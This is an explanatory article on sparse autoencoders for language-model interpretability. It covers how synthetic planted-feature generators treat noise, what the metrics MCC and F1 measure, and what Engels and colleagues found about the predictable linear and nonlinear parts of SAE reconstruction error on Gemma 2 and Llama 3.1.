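# Noise in synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders, and the structure of their error on language models

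## Sparse autoencoders, planted features and the meanings of noise

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as text in French or a mention of a dog. The approximation always leaves some error, and how researchers interpret it depends on what they think the activity contains besides such directions. In tests on artificial data, the experimenter plants the directions, and the program that makes the data adds either nothing else or featureless random noise. On real language models, the error is partly predictable from the input.

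### Activations, features and superposition

As a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, the activation vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses only models with $d$ below 5,000.

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in this space and that the strength of the concept on a given input is the amount of that direction in $x$. We call the direction, scaled to length one, a feature direction $v_i$, and the amount its coefficient $c_i$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Counterexamples include concepts that models represent as points on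 a circle, which no single direction captures.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the further hypothesis that models represent more than $d$ features by letting their directions overlap, which works because few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane at 120° to each other, so that the inner product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with coefficient 2, the inner products of $x$ with the three directions are $2, -1, -1$, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the coefficients exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and $x$ is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

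### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a long list of mostly zero numbers $z \in \mathbb{R}^m$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. The $m$ entries of $z$ are the latents, and $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $w_j$, is the direction that latent $j$ contributes when it fires (takes a nonzero value). These columns are the dictionary. Training minimises

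$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)\big],$$

where $S$ penalises lists with many nonzero entries and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The activation function $\sigma$ determines which latents fire. Early SAEs set negative values to zero and used the sum of the latents' sizes as the penalty $S$. This penalty discourages large values as well as firing, so these SAEs learn coefficients that are too small, a fault known as shrinkage. The later TopK and JumpReLU designs avoid it. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent, keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, and penalises the number of latents that fire. If the values before $\sigma$ are $3.0, 2.1, 0.4$ and $-1.0$, TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the $3.0$, while JumpReLU with every threshold at $0.5$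 keeps $3.0$ and $2.1$. BatchTopK, a common variant of TopK, fixes the total number of firings over a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

### Why the true features are unknown, and what planting them does

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare a dictionary against. Training sets the model's weights without naming any features, and a researcher who records activations gets only the sums $x$, not the $v_i$ and $c_i$ that went into them. Different dictionaries may approximate the same vectors about equally well. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from two trained SAEs that both reconstruct the same activations to within a small error, and derives conditions under which their dictionaries must nearly agree. It is also unclear whether a list of linear features exists at all.

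Researchers therefore judge SAEs on language models by proxies, such as the size of the reconstruction error or how well a verbal description predicts when a latent fires. According to the documentation of Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, these proxies are noisy enough that it is hard to tell whether an SAE design is better or just different. A planted-feature generator avoids this problem. The program chooses the directions itself, draws coefficients for them, and adds up the scaled directions to make artificial activation vectors, so the experimenter can check an SAE's dictionary against the directions that made the data.

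One equation covers both cases:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i v_i + b + n.$$

Here $N$ is the number of true features, most of the $c_i$ are zero on any one input, $b$ is a constant offset, and $n$ is whatever is left. In a generator, the programmer defines $n$. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) omits it, while *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) includes it as an explicit added term in its artificial data.

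For a language model, the meaning of $n$ is less clear. Shi and colleagues describe the corresponding term as "unmodeled structure or noise". Engels and colleagues call it the dense component, and allow that it might be Gaussian noise, features that do not lie along directions, or anything else that no low-dimensional linear subspace contains. A language model computes the same activation vector every time it processes the same text (rounding aside), so $n$ cannot be a fresh random draw as it is in a generator. It must be something the model computed that the sparse sum fails to describe. Treating $n$ as random is a modelling choice, which may be good or bad.

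### Measures of reconstruction and of recovery

The reconstruction error is $x - \hat x$. Its usual summary is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2},$$

and many papers report explained variance, which is one minus this. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents that fire on an input, $\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert_0$. Comparisons between SAEs usually hold L0 fixed, since an SAE with more latents to spend reconstructs better.

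Neither number shows whether the dictionary is right. That takes a recovery score, and recovery scores need planted features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It takes the absolute cosine between every decoder column and every true direction, finds the one-to-one pairing $\mathcal{P}$ with the highest total, and averages over the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \lvert w_j^\top v_i\rvert .$$

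A score of 1 means that every pair lines up perfectly, but even a useless dictionary scores above 0. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, so a dictionary of random directions would also score somewhere near 0.15.

The F1 score compares firings. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was really active, recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent caught, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

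$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

If a feature is active on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 120, 80 of them correctly, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in its input while recovering few of the planted directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance and recovered almost none of the directions, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two variants of the data. Decode Research's published results show a milder mismatch between variance explained and recovery. At an L0 of 25, a Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one after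 another, explains 84% of the variance with an F1 of 0.45, while a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries, explains 78% with an F1 of 0.88.

A noise term makes FVU even harder to interpret. Suppose a generator adds independent noise that carries 10% of the total variance. An SAE that returned exactly the planted sum would have an FVU of 0.10. An SAE that also copied some of the noise would have a lower FVU, and so would look better.

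### Four things called noise

The literature uses "noise" for at least four things, and only one of them is the generator's $n$, a random term that the program draws and adds to the planted sum.

Interference is something else. When an encoder reads the strength of feature $i$ by projecting $x$ onto $v_i$, it gets (leaving out the offset)

$$v_i^\top x = c_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_j\, v_i^\top v_j + v_i^\top n ,$$

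which is the split into signal, cross-talk and residual that Shi and colleagues use, for a readout along the feature's own direction. The middle term is the interference. Take the three directions at 120° again, now with coefficients 2, 1 and 0. Reading along the second direction gives $1 - 1 = 0$, so a feature that is plainly active looks absent, although the data contain no random term. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this effect superposition noise. It comes entirely from the geometry of the directions and from which features are active together. An encoder that took the other features into account could in principle remove it, and no encoder could do that for an independent random term.

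The reconstruction error $x - \hat x$ depends on the SAE, so another SAE on the same data will have a different error. The symbol $\epsilon$ is a term in the formula that generates the data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, whereas in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* it is what a trained SAE fails to reconstruct.

The last kind of noise is scatter between runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso complain that scores on SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs trained on language models, vary a good deal from run to run. In their own benchmark, the F1 scores of SAEs trained from different random seeds have a standard deviation below 0.005. This scatter affects how many SAEs one has to train before trusting a comparison, but not what activations contain, so it can be set aside.

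### White, coloured and input-dependent noise

When noise means the generator's $n$, the properties that matter are how $n$ spreads over directions and whether it depends on the features. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $n$. A readout along a unit vector $v$ picks up noise with variance $v^\top \Sigma v$.

White noise has the same variance in every direction and is independent of the signal. With two-dimensional Gaussian noise of covariance $\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$, a readout along any direction has noise variance 1. A latent with a firing threshold of 1.5 would fire on noise alone for about 7% of inputs, whatever its direction.

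Coloured noise has unequal variance by direction. With $\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1.8 & 0\\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}$ the total variance is still 2, so a measure that only adds up squared error gives the same result for this noise as for white noise. The latent with threshold 1.5 fires falsely on about 13% of inputs if it points along the first axis, and on about 0.04% if it points along the second. Coloured noise also gives an SAE something to learn. Latents pointing both ways along the first axis could reconstruct most of the noise, though they would fire often. White noise in many dimensions has no single axis along which latents could do this.

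Input-dependent noise changes with the features that are active. Suppose a feature lies along the first axis, with coefficient 4 on a quarter of inputs and 0 on the rest, and let $n = \tfrac12 c\,u$, where $u$ is the white noise from the example above. The noise then has variance 4 in every direction on the quarter of inputs where the feature is active, and is zero on the rest. Pooled over all inputs, its covariance matrix is the same as in the white example, so to detect the difference one would have to check whether the size of the noise depends on the input.

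The noise $n$ can also depend on the input without any randomness. If $n = (0,\, c^2/8)$, the activation moves along a parabola as the coefficient $c$ varies, passing through $(2, 0.5)$ at $c = 2$ and $(4, 2)$ at $c = 4$. A model that allows only straight feature directions has to treat the curvature as noise, even though the feature's strength determines it completely. Structured noise is the common name here for both coloured and input-dependent noise.

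### Why an SAE's error is not the noise

It is tempting to train an SAE, subtract its output from the activations and call the remainder $n$. The algebra allows this only for a perfect SAE. Suppose the SAE has learned some of the true features, with directions $\hat v_i$ and coefficients $\hat c_i$ that are only approximately right, and has the offset right. Then, following the decomposition of Engels and colleagues,

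$$x - \hat x \;=\; n \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{learned}} \big(c_i v_i - \hat c_i \hat v_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{absent}} c_i v_i}_{\text{absent features}} .$$

In a two-dimensional example, two features lie along the axes with coefficients 3 and 1, and the noise is $n = (0.2, -0.1)$, so the input is $x = (3.2, 0.9)$. An SAE that has learned only the first feature, and outputs 90% of the input's first coordinate, returns $(2.88, 0)$. Its error is $(0.32, 0.9)$. The missing second feature contributes $(0, 1)$ to that error, the wrong coefficient contributes $(0.12, 0)$, and the noise contributes the remaining $(0.2, -0.1)$. This breakdown can't be recovered from the error vector alone.

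The error can also be smaller than the noise. An SAE with both directions right and both latents firing can reproduce $(3.2, 0.9)$ with zero error, because it has absorbed $n$ into its two coefficients. This problem is general. The encoder receives $x$ with the noise already mixed in, so its estimate of a coefficient includes whatever part of $n$ lies along the active directions. With white noise in many dimensions, the SAE absorbs little of the noise. For example, an SAE that picks the right 34 directions in a 768-dimensional space and fits their coefficients by least squares absorbs 34/768 of it, or about 4%. With coloured noise, the share could be much larger if the noise is concentrated where the active features point.

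With planted features, an experimenter can compute every term of the decomposition because the program records each $c_i$, $v_i$ and $n$. On a language model, only the total is available, so any estimate of $n$ requires an assumption about how the terms behave, for instance that the contribution of absent features shrinks as the dictionary grows while $n$ stays constant.

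## What noise the synthetic generators contain

Five of the data models that researchers have used since 2025 to study SAEs have no random noise term $n$. Each makes an activation as a weighted sum of planted directions, and two of them add a constant offset. Readers therefore can't assume that a synthetic generator adds noise. These five models don't cover the whole field, though, so they don't show that added noise is rare. At least one other generator, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, has an explicit noise term.

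### Five data models

Two of the five come from theoretical work. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a new SAE training method recovers every planted feature for data of the form $X = HV$. Each row of $X$ is an activation, the rows of $V$ are the feature directions, and each row of $H$ holds the coefficients for one activation, at most $s$ of them nonzero. The paper introduces the idea for language models as $x \approx h^\top V$, but its data model uses an equality, which leaves out whatever made the relation approximate.

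Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study why SAEs and related methods converge to wrong dictionaries. They built a benchmark, the Linear Representation Bench, to satisfy their theory's assumptions exactly. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use planted data to find out why many latents never fire. The remaining two generators are Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench and the one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

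| Data model | Planted features | Dimension | Active per input | Random noise term and level | Interference, as a share of a typical coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | more than $d$, polynomial in $d$ | $d$ | at most $s$ | none | about $\sqrt{s/d}$ |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | none | 0.11 or less |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 on average | none | 0.45 |
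| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 on average | none; constant offset of length 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Simon and colleagues | 100 | 50 | exactly 5 | none; constant offset in one coordinate | 0.32 |

The last column is a rough calculation, explained below, of how much the other active features disturb a simple readout.

The generators differ mostly in how they choose directions and firings. Simon and colleagues draw their directions at random from the unit sphere, as does *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Tang and colleagues start from random directions and then move them by gradient descent until no two have an inner product above 0.1. The simplest firing scheme is an independent coin flip for each feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, either all features have the same chance of firing, 0.00625, or each has its own, drawn from a range from about 3 in a million to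 about 6 in 100. Firing sizes come from a log-normal distribution in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from an exponential distribution shifted upwards in the Linear Representation Bench, and from the absolute value of a normal draw plus 0.5 in the data of Simon and colleagues.

SynthSAEBench has the most elaborate generator. For each input, the program draws one normally distributed score per feature, and feature $i$ fires if its score exceeds a threshold that matches its firing probability $p_i$. A feature with $p_i = 0.4$ fires when its score is above 0.25, and one with $p_i = 0.0005$ when its score is above 3.29. The scores are correlated, so some features tend to fire together. The program then uses a hierarchy to remove some of the firings. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can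 fire. Each feature that still fires gets a size from a normal distribution whose mean lies between 4 and 5, with negative values set to zero. The parameters give activations an average length of 28, to match layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

This recipe draws the initial directions, the firing scores, the sizes and the direction of the offset from normal distributions. All of these draws go into the $v_i$, the $c_i$ or the constant $b$, so none of them adds a separate Gaussian noise term. The toolkit also lets a user alter the coefficients before the sum, which is how it implements the hierarchy, but that only changes how strongly planted features fire. The resulting vector therefore consists entirely of planted features and the constant offset.

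### What an SAE meets in place of noise

Features can still be hard to read from data without $n$, because they interfere with one another. Suppose $k$ features are active, all with coefficient $c$ and random directions in $d$ dimensions. A readout along the direction of an inactive feature should give zero, but each active feature adds $c$ times an inner product with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so the interference has a standard deviation of about $c\sqrt{k/d}$. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions this is $0.45\,c$, nearly half the signal from an active feature. With 10 in 768 it is $0.11\,c$, and probably somewhat less for Tang and colleagues, who pushed their directions apart. Vector lengths provide a check for SynthSAEBench, where a length of 28 gives a squared length of 784, or a variance of about 1 per direction over 768 dimensions, compared with coefficients of 4 to 5.

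To an encoder that reads each feature along its own direction, the interference in these generators looks much like white Gaussian noise, because a sum of many small, roughly independent terms is close to normally distributed and random directions favour no axis. This may be part of why leaving $n$ out seems harmless. Adding white noise to SynthSAEBench, at 10% of the total variance, would raise the disturbance on such a readout only from about 1.0 to about 1.05. Noise concentrated in a few directions could disturb some readouts far more.

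In SynthSAEBench, a better readout avoids much of the interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers on the activations, with the true firings as labels, and these detected the 4,096 most frequent features almost perfectly (mean F1 of 0.974). They also varied the interference by keeping the 16,384 features and raising the dimension from 256 to 1,536, which lowers the disturbance in the last column from about 0.36 to 0.15. As interference rose, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the planted features less well. Of the five sets of experiments, this one comes closest to testing what an SAE does with a component it should ignore.

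Features missing from an SAE's dictionary also cause error in noise-free data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, arguing that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a later study that trains 35 SAEs on the same generator, assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the first 4,096 features and not the other 12,288. For comparison, it includes an oracle whose decoder holds the first 4,096 true directions and whose encoder returns their exact coefficients. The oracle has perfect recovery scores by construction, but its reconstruction still has an error, which, apart from a constant offset, consists of the features outside its dictionary. This error is sparse, has preferred directions and depends on the input, so it is far from white.

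Of the five added terms, only the constant offset of Simon and colleagues comes from a measurement on real networks. They found that in some networks, mostly for vision and biology, a few coordinates of the activation vector hold large values that barely change from input to input. They measure this with $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Their generator adds a fixed number to one coordinate of every activation, and they vary that number so that $\gamma$ ranges from about 1 to 50. Their settings imply that the planted features alone give $\lVert\sigma\rVert \approx 3.1$, so $\gamma = 10$ requires an offset of about 31.

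An offset like this is not noise in the sense of $n$, since it is the same on every input and an SAE's own offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ can in principle absorb it. But at the start of training, a latent whose encoder direction points away from $\mu$ gets a large negative value on every input and never fires. Simon and colleagues derive that a fraction $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$ of latents start out dead this way, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C \approx 4.26$ for 100,000 test inputs. At $\gamma = 10$ that is about a third. The planted data matched this formula closely, and across 454 combinations of model and layer the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of such dead latents was 0.82. One could use the same method to choose a noise term on evidence, by measuring a property of real activations, planting it, and checking that the planted data reproduce its effects.

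### Where the Gaussian assumption comes from

SAEs descend from dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing and statistics that tries to recover a set of directions from sparse mixtures of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their generator as an extension of that field's Bernoulli–Gaussian model, for which they cite a 2010 paper by Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass. In this model, each coefficient is the product of a coin flip, which decides whether the feature is active, and a normal draw, which decides its size. The "Gaussian" in the name refers to the coefficients, so it is a mistake to trace an additive noise term back to this model.

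The additive term has its place in a different kind of result. A recovery theorem gives conditions under which some procedure returns the true directions, up to their order and sign. To extend such a theorem to imperfect data one has to assume something about the imperfection, and the standard assumption is

$$x = \sum_i c_i v_i + n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[n \mid c] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[n n^\top \mid c] = \sigma^2 I .$$

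The term $n$ is white noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Proofs usually also require large values of $n$ to be very unlikely or impossible. The result is weaker than in the noiseless case, because the procedure is only shown to find directions close to the true ones, with an error that grows with $\sigma$.

White Gaussian noise is convenient because a single number, its variance, describes it. A general covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 free entries, and noise that depends on the input needs such a matrix for every combination of active features. Rotation also leaves the distribution of white Gaussian noise unchanged, so an argument about one feature direction holds for all of them.

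Thresholds become easy to prove as well. Take $N$ inactive features and read along each of their directions, leaving interference aside. Each readout is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that at least one exceeds $t$ is at most $N e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. To keep this below $\delta$ it is enough to set

$$t = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)} .$$

For 16,384 features and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives $t \approx 5.35\,\sigma$, and doubling the number of features raises it only to $5.48\,\sigma$. An active feature with a coefficient of at least $2t$ exceeds the threshold with similar confidence. If the smallest coefficient is 4, the argument therefore holds for $\sigma$ up to about 0.37. With coloured noise, the same proof needs the variance $v_i^\top \Sigma v_i$ along every feature direction, which requires knowing the directions one is trying to find.

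White noise also enters through the SAE's training objective, even when the data have none. If $n$ is white and Gaussian, the negative log-probability of $x$ given the coefficients is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i c_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \text{const},$$

so minimising squared error amounts to finding the most probable coefficients under white noise. If one further supposes that the coefficients follow an exponential distribution with mean $\beta$, the most probable coefficients minimise squared error plus $\lambda \sum_i c_i$ with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/\beta$. This is the objective of the early SAEs. On this reading the sparsity penalty implies a noise level, and for noise-free data the right penalty would be vanishingly small. A larger one causes shrinkage. With $\lambda = 1$ and a lone feature of coefficient 2, the SAE minimises $(2-z)^2 + z$ and returns 1.5.

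It is reasonable to expect $n$ to be roughly Gaussian in real activations if it is the sum of many small unmodelled contributions. But this gives no reason to expect equal variance in every direction or independence from the active features, and the proofs above rely on both.

### An objection from 2022

An early SAE test, posted online in 2022, used synthetic data with no noise term. The data had 512 random directions planted in 256 dimensions, with 5 active on average, and the SAE recovered them well. Dictionaries of different sizes agreed with one another on this data but agreed poorly on activations from a small language model, where even a dictionary with 102,400 entries had no unused ones. The researchers listed irreducible noise in the activations as one possible reason for these differences.

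A commenter expected real activations to be noisy, and worried that fitting the noise could use up many sparse features unless the data points vastly outnumbered the parameters. The commenter therefore asked whether the reported losses came from the training data or from fresh data, and they came from the training data. One of the researchers agreed that noise might be an issue and strongly suspected that some of the odd results came from having too few data points. The researchers had stored about 15 million activation vectors, or roughly 150 for each entry of the largest dictionary.

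A latent that fires rarely can overfit by turning towards the noise in the few training vectors on which it fires, which lowers the training loss. If the noise is white, this barely helps on new data, because in 256 dimensions a direction fitted to one noise vector captures on average only 1/256, or about 0.4%, of the variance of another. Comparing training loss with held-out loss would therefore reveal the overfitting. Structured noise recurs, so a latent fitted to it also reduces the error on new inputs, and a held-out test will not reveal that it has fitted noise.

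More data would thus resolve the commenter's worry only for white noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train on 200 million samples, enough that an SAE with 4,096 latents has little chance to memorise anything. Tang and colleagues train SAEs with 16,000 latents on 100,000 samples by default, or about six per latent. Adding any noise to that set-up would probably lead to overfitting.

The commenter also proposed a control: train an SAE on data that clearly do not have many features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussian clusters, and see whether it finds features anyway. None of the five generators above produces such data. The 2022 researchers did try noise in another role, training denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. These also recovered the planted directions, but the match was slightly worse, and the range of noise levels that worked was narrower than the range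 of sparsity penalties. The researchers dropped the noise to avoid tuning another setting.

### The limits the authors state

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their simple data as a best case. They argue that an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction has little hope on a real model. This argument is sound for designs that fail, but it doesn't show that a design that does well on clean data will also do well when part of the activation is unmodelled, or that the ranking of designs will stay the same. To support those conclusions, they rely on the benchmark's agreement with known results on language models, such as the finding that Matryoshka SAEs detect features well but reconstruct poorly. That agreement is evidence, though it concerns broad patterns.

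They acknowledge that some concepts may not have linear feature directions, that the correlations and hierarchy are simplified, and that they model no complex geometry apart from interference. They also don't know what number of features, correlations or amount of superposition would match a language model. They consider the most important limitation to be "unknown unknowns", phenomena in real networks that they haven't thought to model. They don't list the missing noise term as a separate limitation.

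*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is limited by using features that fire independently, unlike those of real networks. The paper predicts that a more realistic setting would only make recovery harder, and it leaves open the question of how to include structured covariances without arbitrary assumptions. These covariances describe correlations between features, but adding coloured noise would raise the same problem, because it requires choosing a covariance matrix for $n$.

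Tang and colleagues also assume independent features, and they acknowledge that some real features are not one-dimensional directions. They also acknowledge that several of their results need extreme sparsity and may degrade at the moderate levels common in practice. The theorem that lets them replace the true loss with a simpler one requires each feature to be active with probability at most $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 1,000 features the limit is 0.001, but the default probability in their own benchmark is 0.01, ten times that limit. If the theorem were applied anyway, its bound on the difference between the two losses would be 100 times the largest possible squared error.

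Simon and colleagues note that their formula treats the varying part of each latent's input as Gaussian. Real activations sometimes have heavier tails, so an occasional extreme input revives latents that are dead according to the formula. They also found layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, where most of the variance lies in a few directions. Latents in these layers die even after the mean is subtracted, which a single constant offset can't reproduce.

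## What has been measured about the error on language models

On a language model, researchers can study only the SAE's total error, for example by testing how well the activation predicts it. Engels and colleagues made the most detailed study of this kind, posted in October 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They found that a linear function of the activation predicts much of the error's size and direction.

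### Models, SAEs and text

The study used three open models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B below) and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Its main tests used 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope (JumpReLU SAEs) and Llama Scope (TopK SAEs). Gemma Scope covers many widths (numbers of latents) and L0 values at a few layers, mainly layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. Llama Scope has a single L0 of 50 and two widths per layer, so the study's findings on the effects of width and L0 all come from the Gemma models.

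Engels and colleagues used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on a random 150,000 of these and scored it on the other 97,000. With $d$ below 5,000, there are at least 30 examples per fitted coefficient for each predicted quantity, so overfitting should be slight. However, the random split puts tokens from the same passage in both sets, so the scores might be somewhat lower on new documents.

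### Predicting the size of the error

Write $e = x - \hat x$ for the reconstruction error. For the norm test, one computes the squared length $\lVert e\rVert^2$ for every activation and finds the vector $a$ and constant $a_0$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top x + a_0 - \lVert e\rVert^2)^2\big]$$

on the fitting data. On the test data, the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top x + a_0 - \lVert e\rVert^2)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\lVert e\rVert^2\big)} .$$

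A score of 0 means that the regression does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means perfect prediction.

A two-dimensional example shows how a linear function can predict a squared length. If an SAE returns 90% of the first coordinate and nothing of the second, its error is $(0.1\,x_1,\ x_2)$. The squared length is $0.01\,x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and the second term dominates unless $x_1$ is large. If the second feature is either off or on with coefficient 1, then $x_2^2 = x_2$, and the linear function with $a = (0, 1)$ predicts that term exactly. If its coefficient varies when it is on, the prediction gets worse, because the squared length grows faster than the coefficient.

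Engels and colleagues report an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95 for predicting error size, across all their combinations of model, layer, width and L0. But they also say the score is low in the first few layers and drops steeply in the last few, so the range probably describes the middle of the network, where most scores lie between 0.8 and 0.95. Error size is less predictable for wider and sparser SAEs. At some layers, the score also falls for SAEs with very high L0.

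A high score would mean little if some simple property of the token determined the error's size. To check this, they repeated the regression on Gemma 2 9B, for SAEs with 131,000 latents, replacing the activation with other predictors: the token's identity, the number of latents that fired, the activation's length and the model's loss on the token. All did much worse than the full activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. This is unsurprising, since earlier research found that the first layers work mostly on one token at a time.

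### Predicting the error vector

The vector test uses the same data to predict all of $e$. It finds the matrix $B$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx + b - e\rVert^2 ,$$

and computes an $R^2$ for each coordinate of $e$ on the test data. The reported score is the average over coordinates. The fit splits every error vector into two parts,

$$e = \underbrace{Bx + b}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

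The SAE in the two-dimensional example has no nonlinear error, because its error, $(0.1\,x_1,\ x_2)$, is exactly the input multiplied by a diagonal matrix with entries 0.1 and 1. If its one latent had a threshold and fired only when $x_1$ exceeded 2, the first coordinate of the error would be $x_1$ below the threshold and $0.1\,x_1$ above it. No single multiple of $x_1$ fits both cases, and the part of the error that the best linear fit misses is the nonlinear error.

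On the real SAEs, the score ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as width and L0 grew. A higher L0 thus mostly makes the error's size easier to predict and its direction harder to predict. The paper's abstract summarizes the results as predicting about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, but the second figure describes only the better SAEs.

The "half" is an average of coordinatewise scores, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, is not necessarily the share of the error's total variance that the regression explains. Suppose the error has two coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the regression explains 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The average score is 0.50, but the regression explains 8.2 of the 10 units of variance, or 82%. If the two variances were swapped, it would explain 18%. The gap between the two measures is probably much smaller over thousands of coordinates,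 but the average alone is not enough to calculate it.

Uniform shrinkage is not the main cause of the linear error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and an error that was simply a tenth of $x$ would be perfectly linear, but $Bx$ would then have a cosine of 1 with $x$. Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of around 0.5, so at most about a quarter of the linear error's squared length lies along the activation. This is weaker evidence against shrinkage that differs between latents, which can also lower the cosine. For example, if $x = (3, 4)$, with one latent along each axis, and only the second latent shrinks, by 20%, the error is $(0, 0.8)$ and its cosine with $x$ is 0.8.

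### How the two parts change as SAEs grow

To compare SAEs whose total error differs, Engels and colleagues divide the nonlinear error by the variance of the activation instead of the variance of the error:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat x + Bx + b\big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert r\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2} .$$

This is the unexplained variance that would remain if one added the best linear correction to the SAE's output.

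At the two middle layers with the most SAEs, layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear part of the error hardly changes with width when L0 is fixed. For SAEs with an L0 near 60 at layer 20, the curve fitted to the total unexplained variance gives about 0.31 at 16,000 latents and 0.22 at a million. At 16,000 latents the linear and nonlinear parts are about equal, so the nonlinear part is about 0.16. If it stays there, only about 0.06 is left for the linear part at a million latents, which is less than a third of the error. Widening the SAE therefore removes linear error while the nonlinear part stays constant, which is also why the score on the vector test falls.

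At other layers (5 and 19 of the 2B model, 9 and 31 of the 9B model), the nonlinear part instead falls somewhat. It falls as L0 rises according to the main text, but as width grows at a fixed L0 according to the appendix. The result is also uncertain, according to the appendix, because Gemma Scope has few SAEs at these layers. The finding that the nonlinear error is constant therefore covers two layers of one family of models, over the range of widths in one collection.

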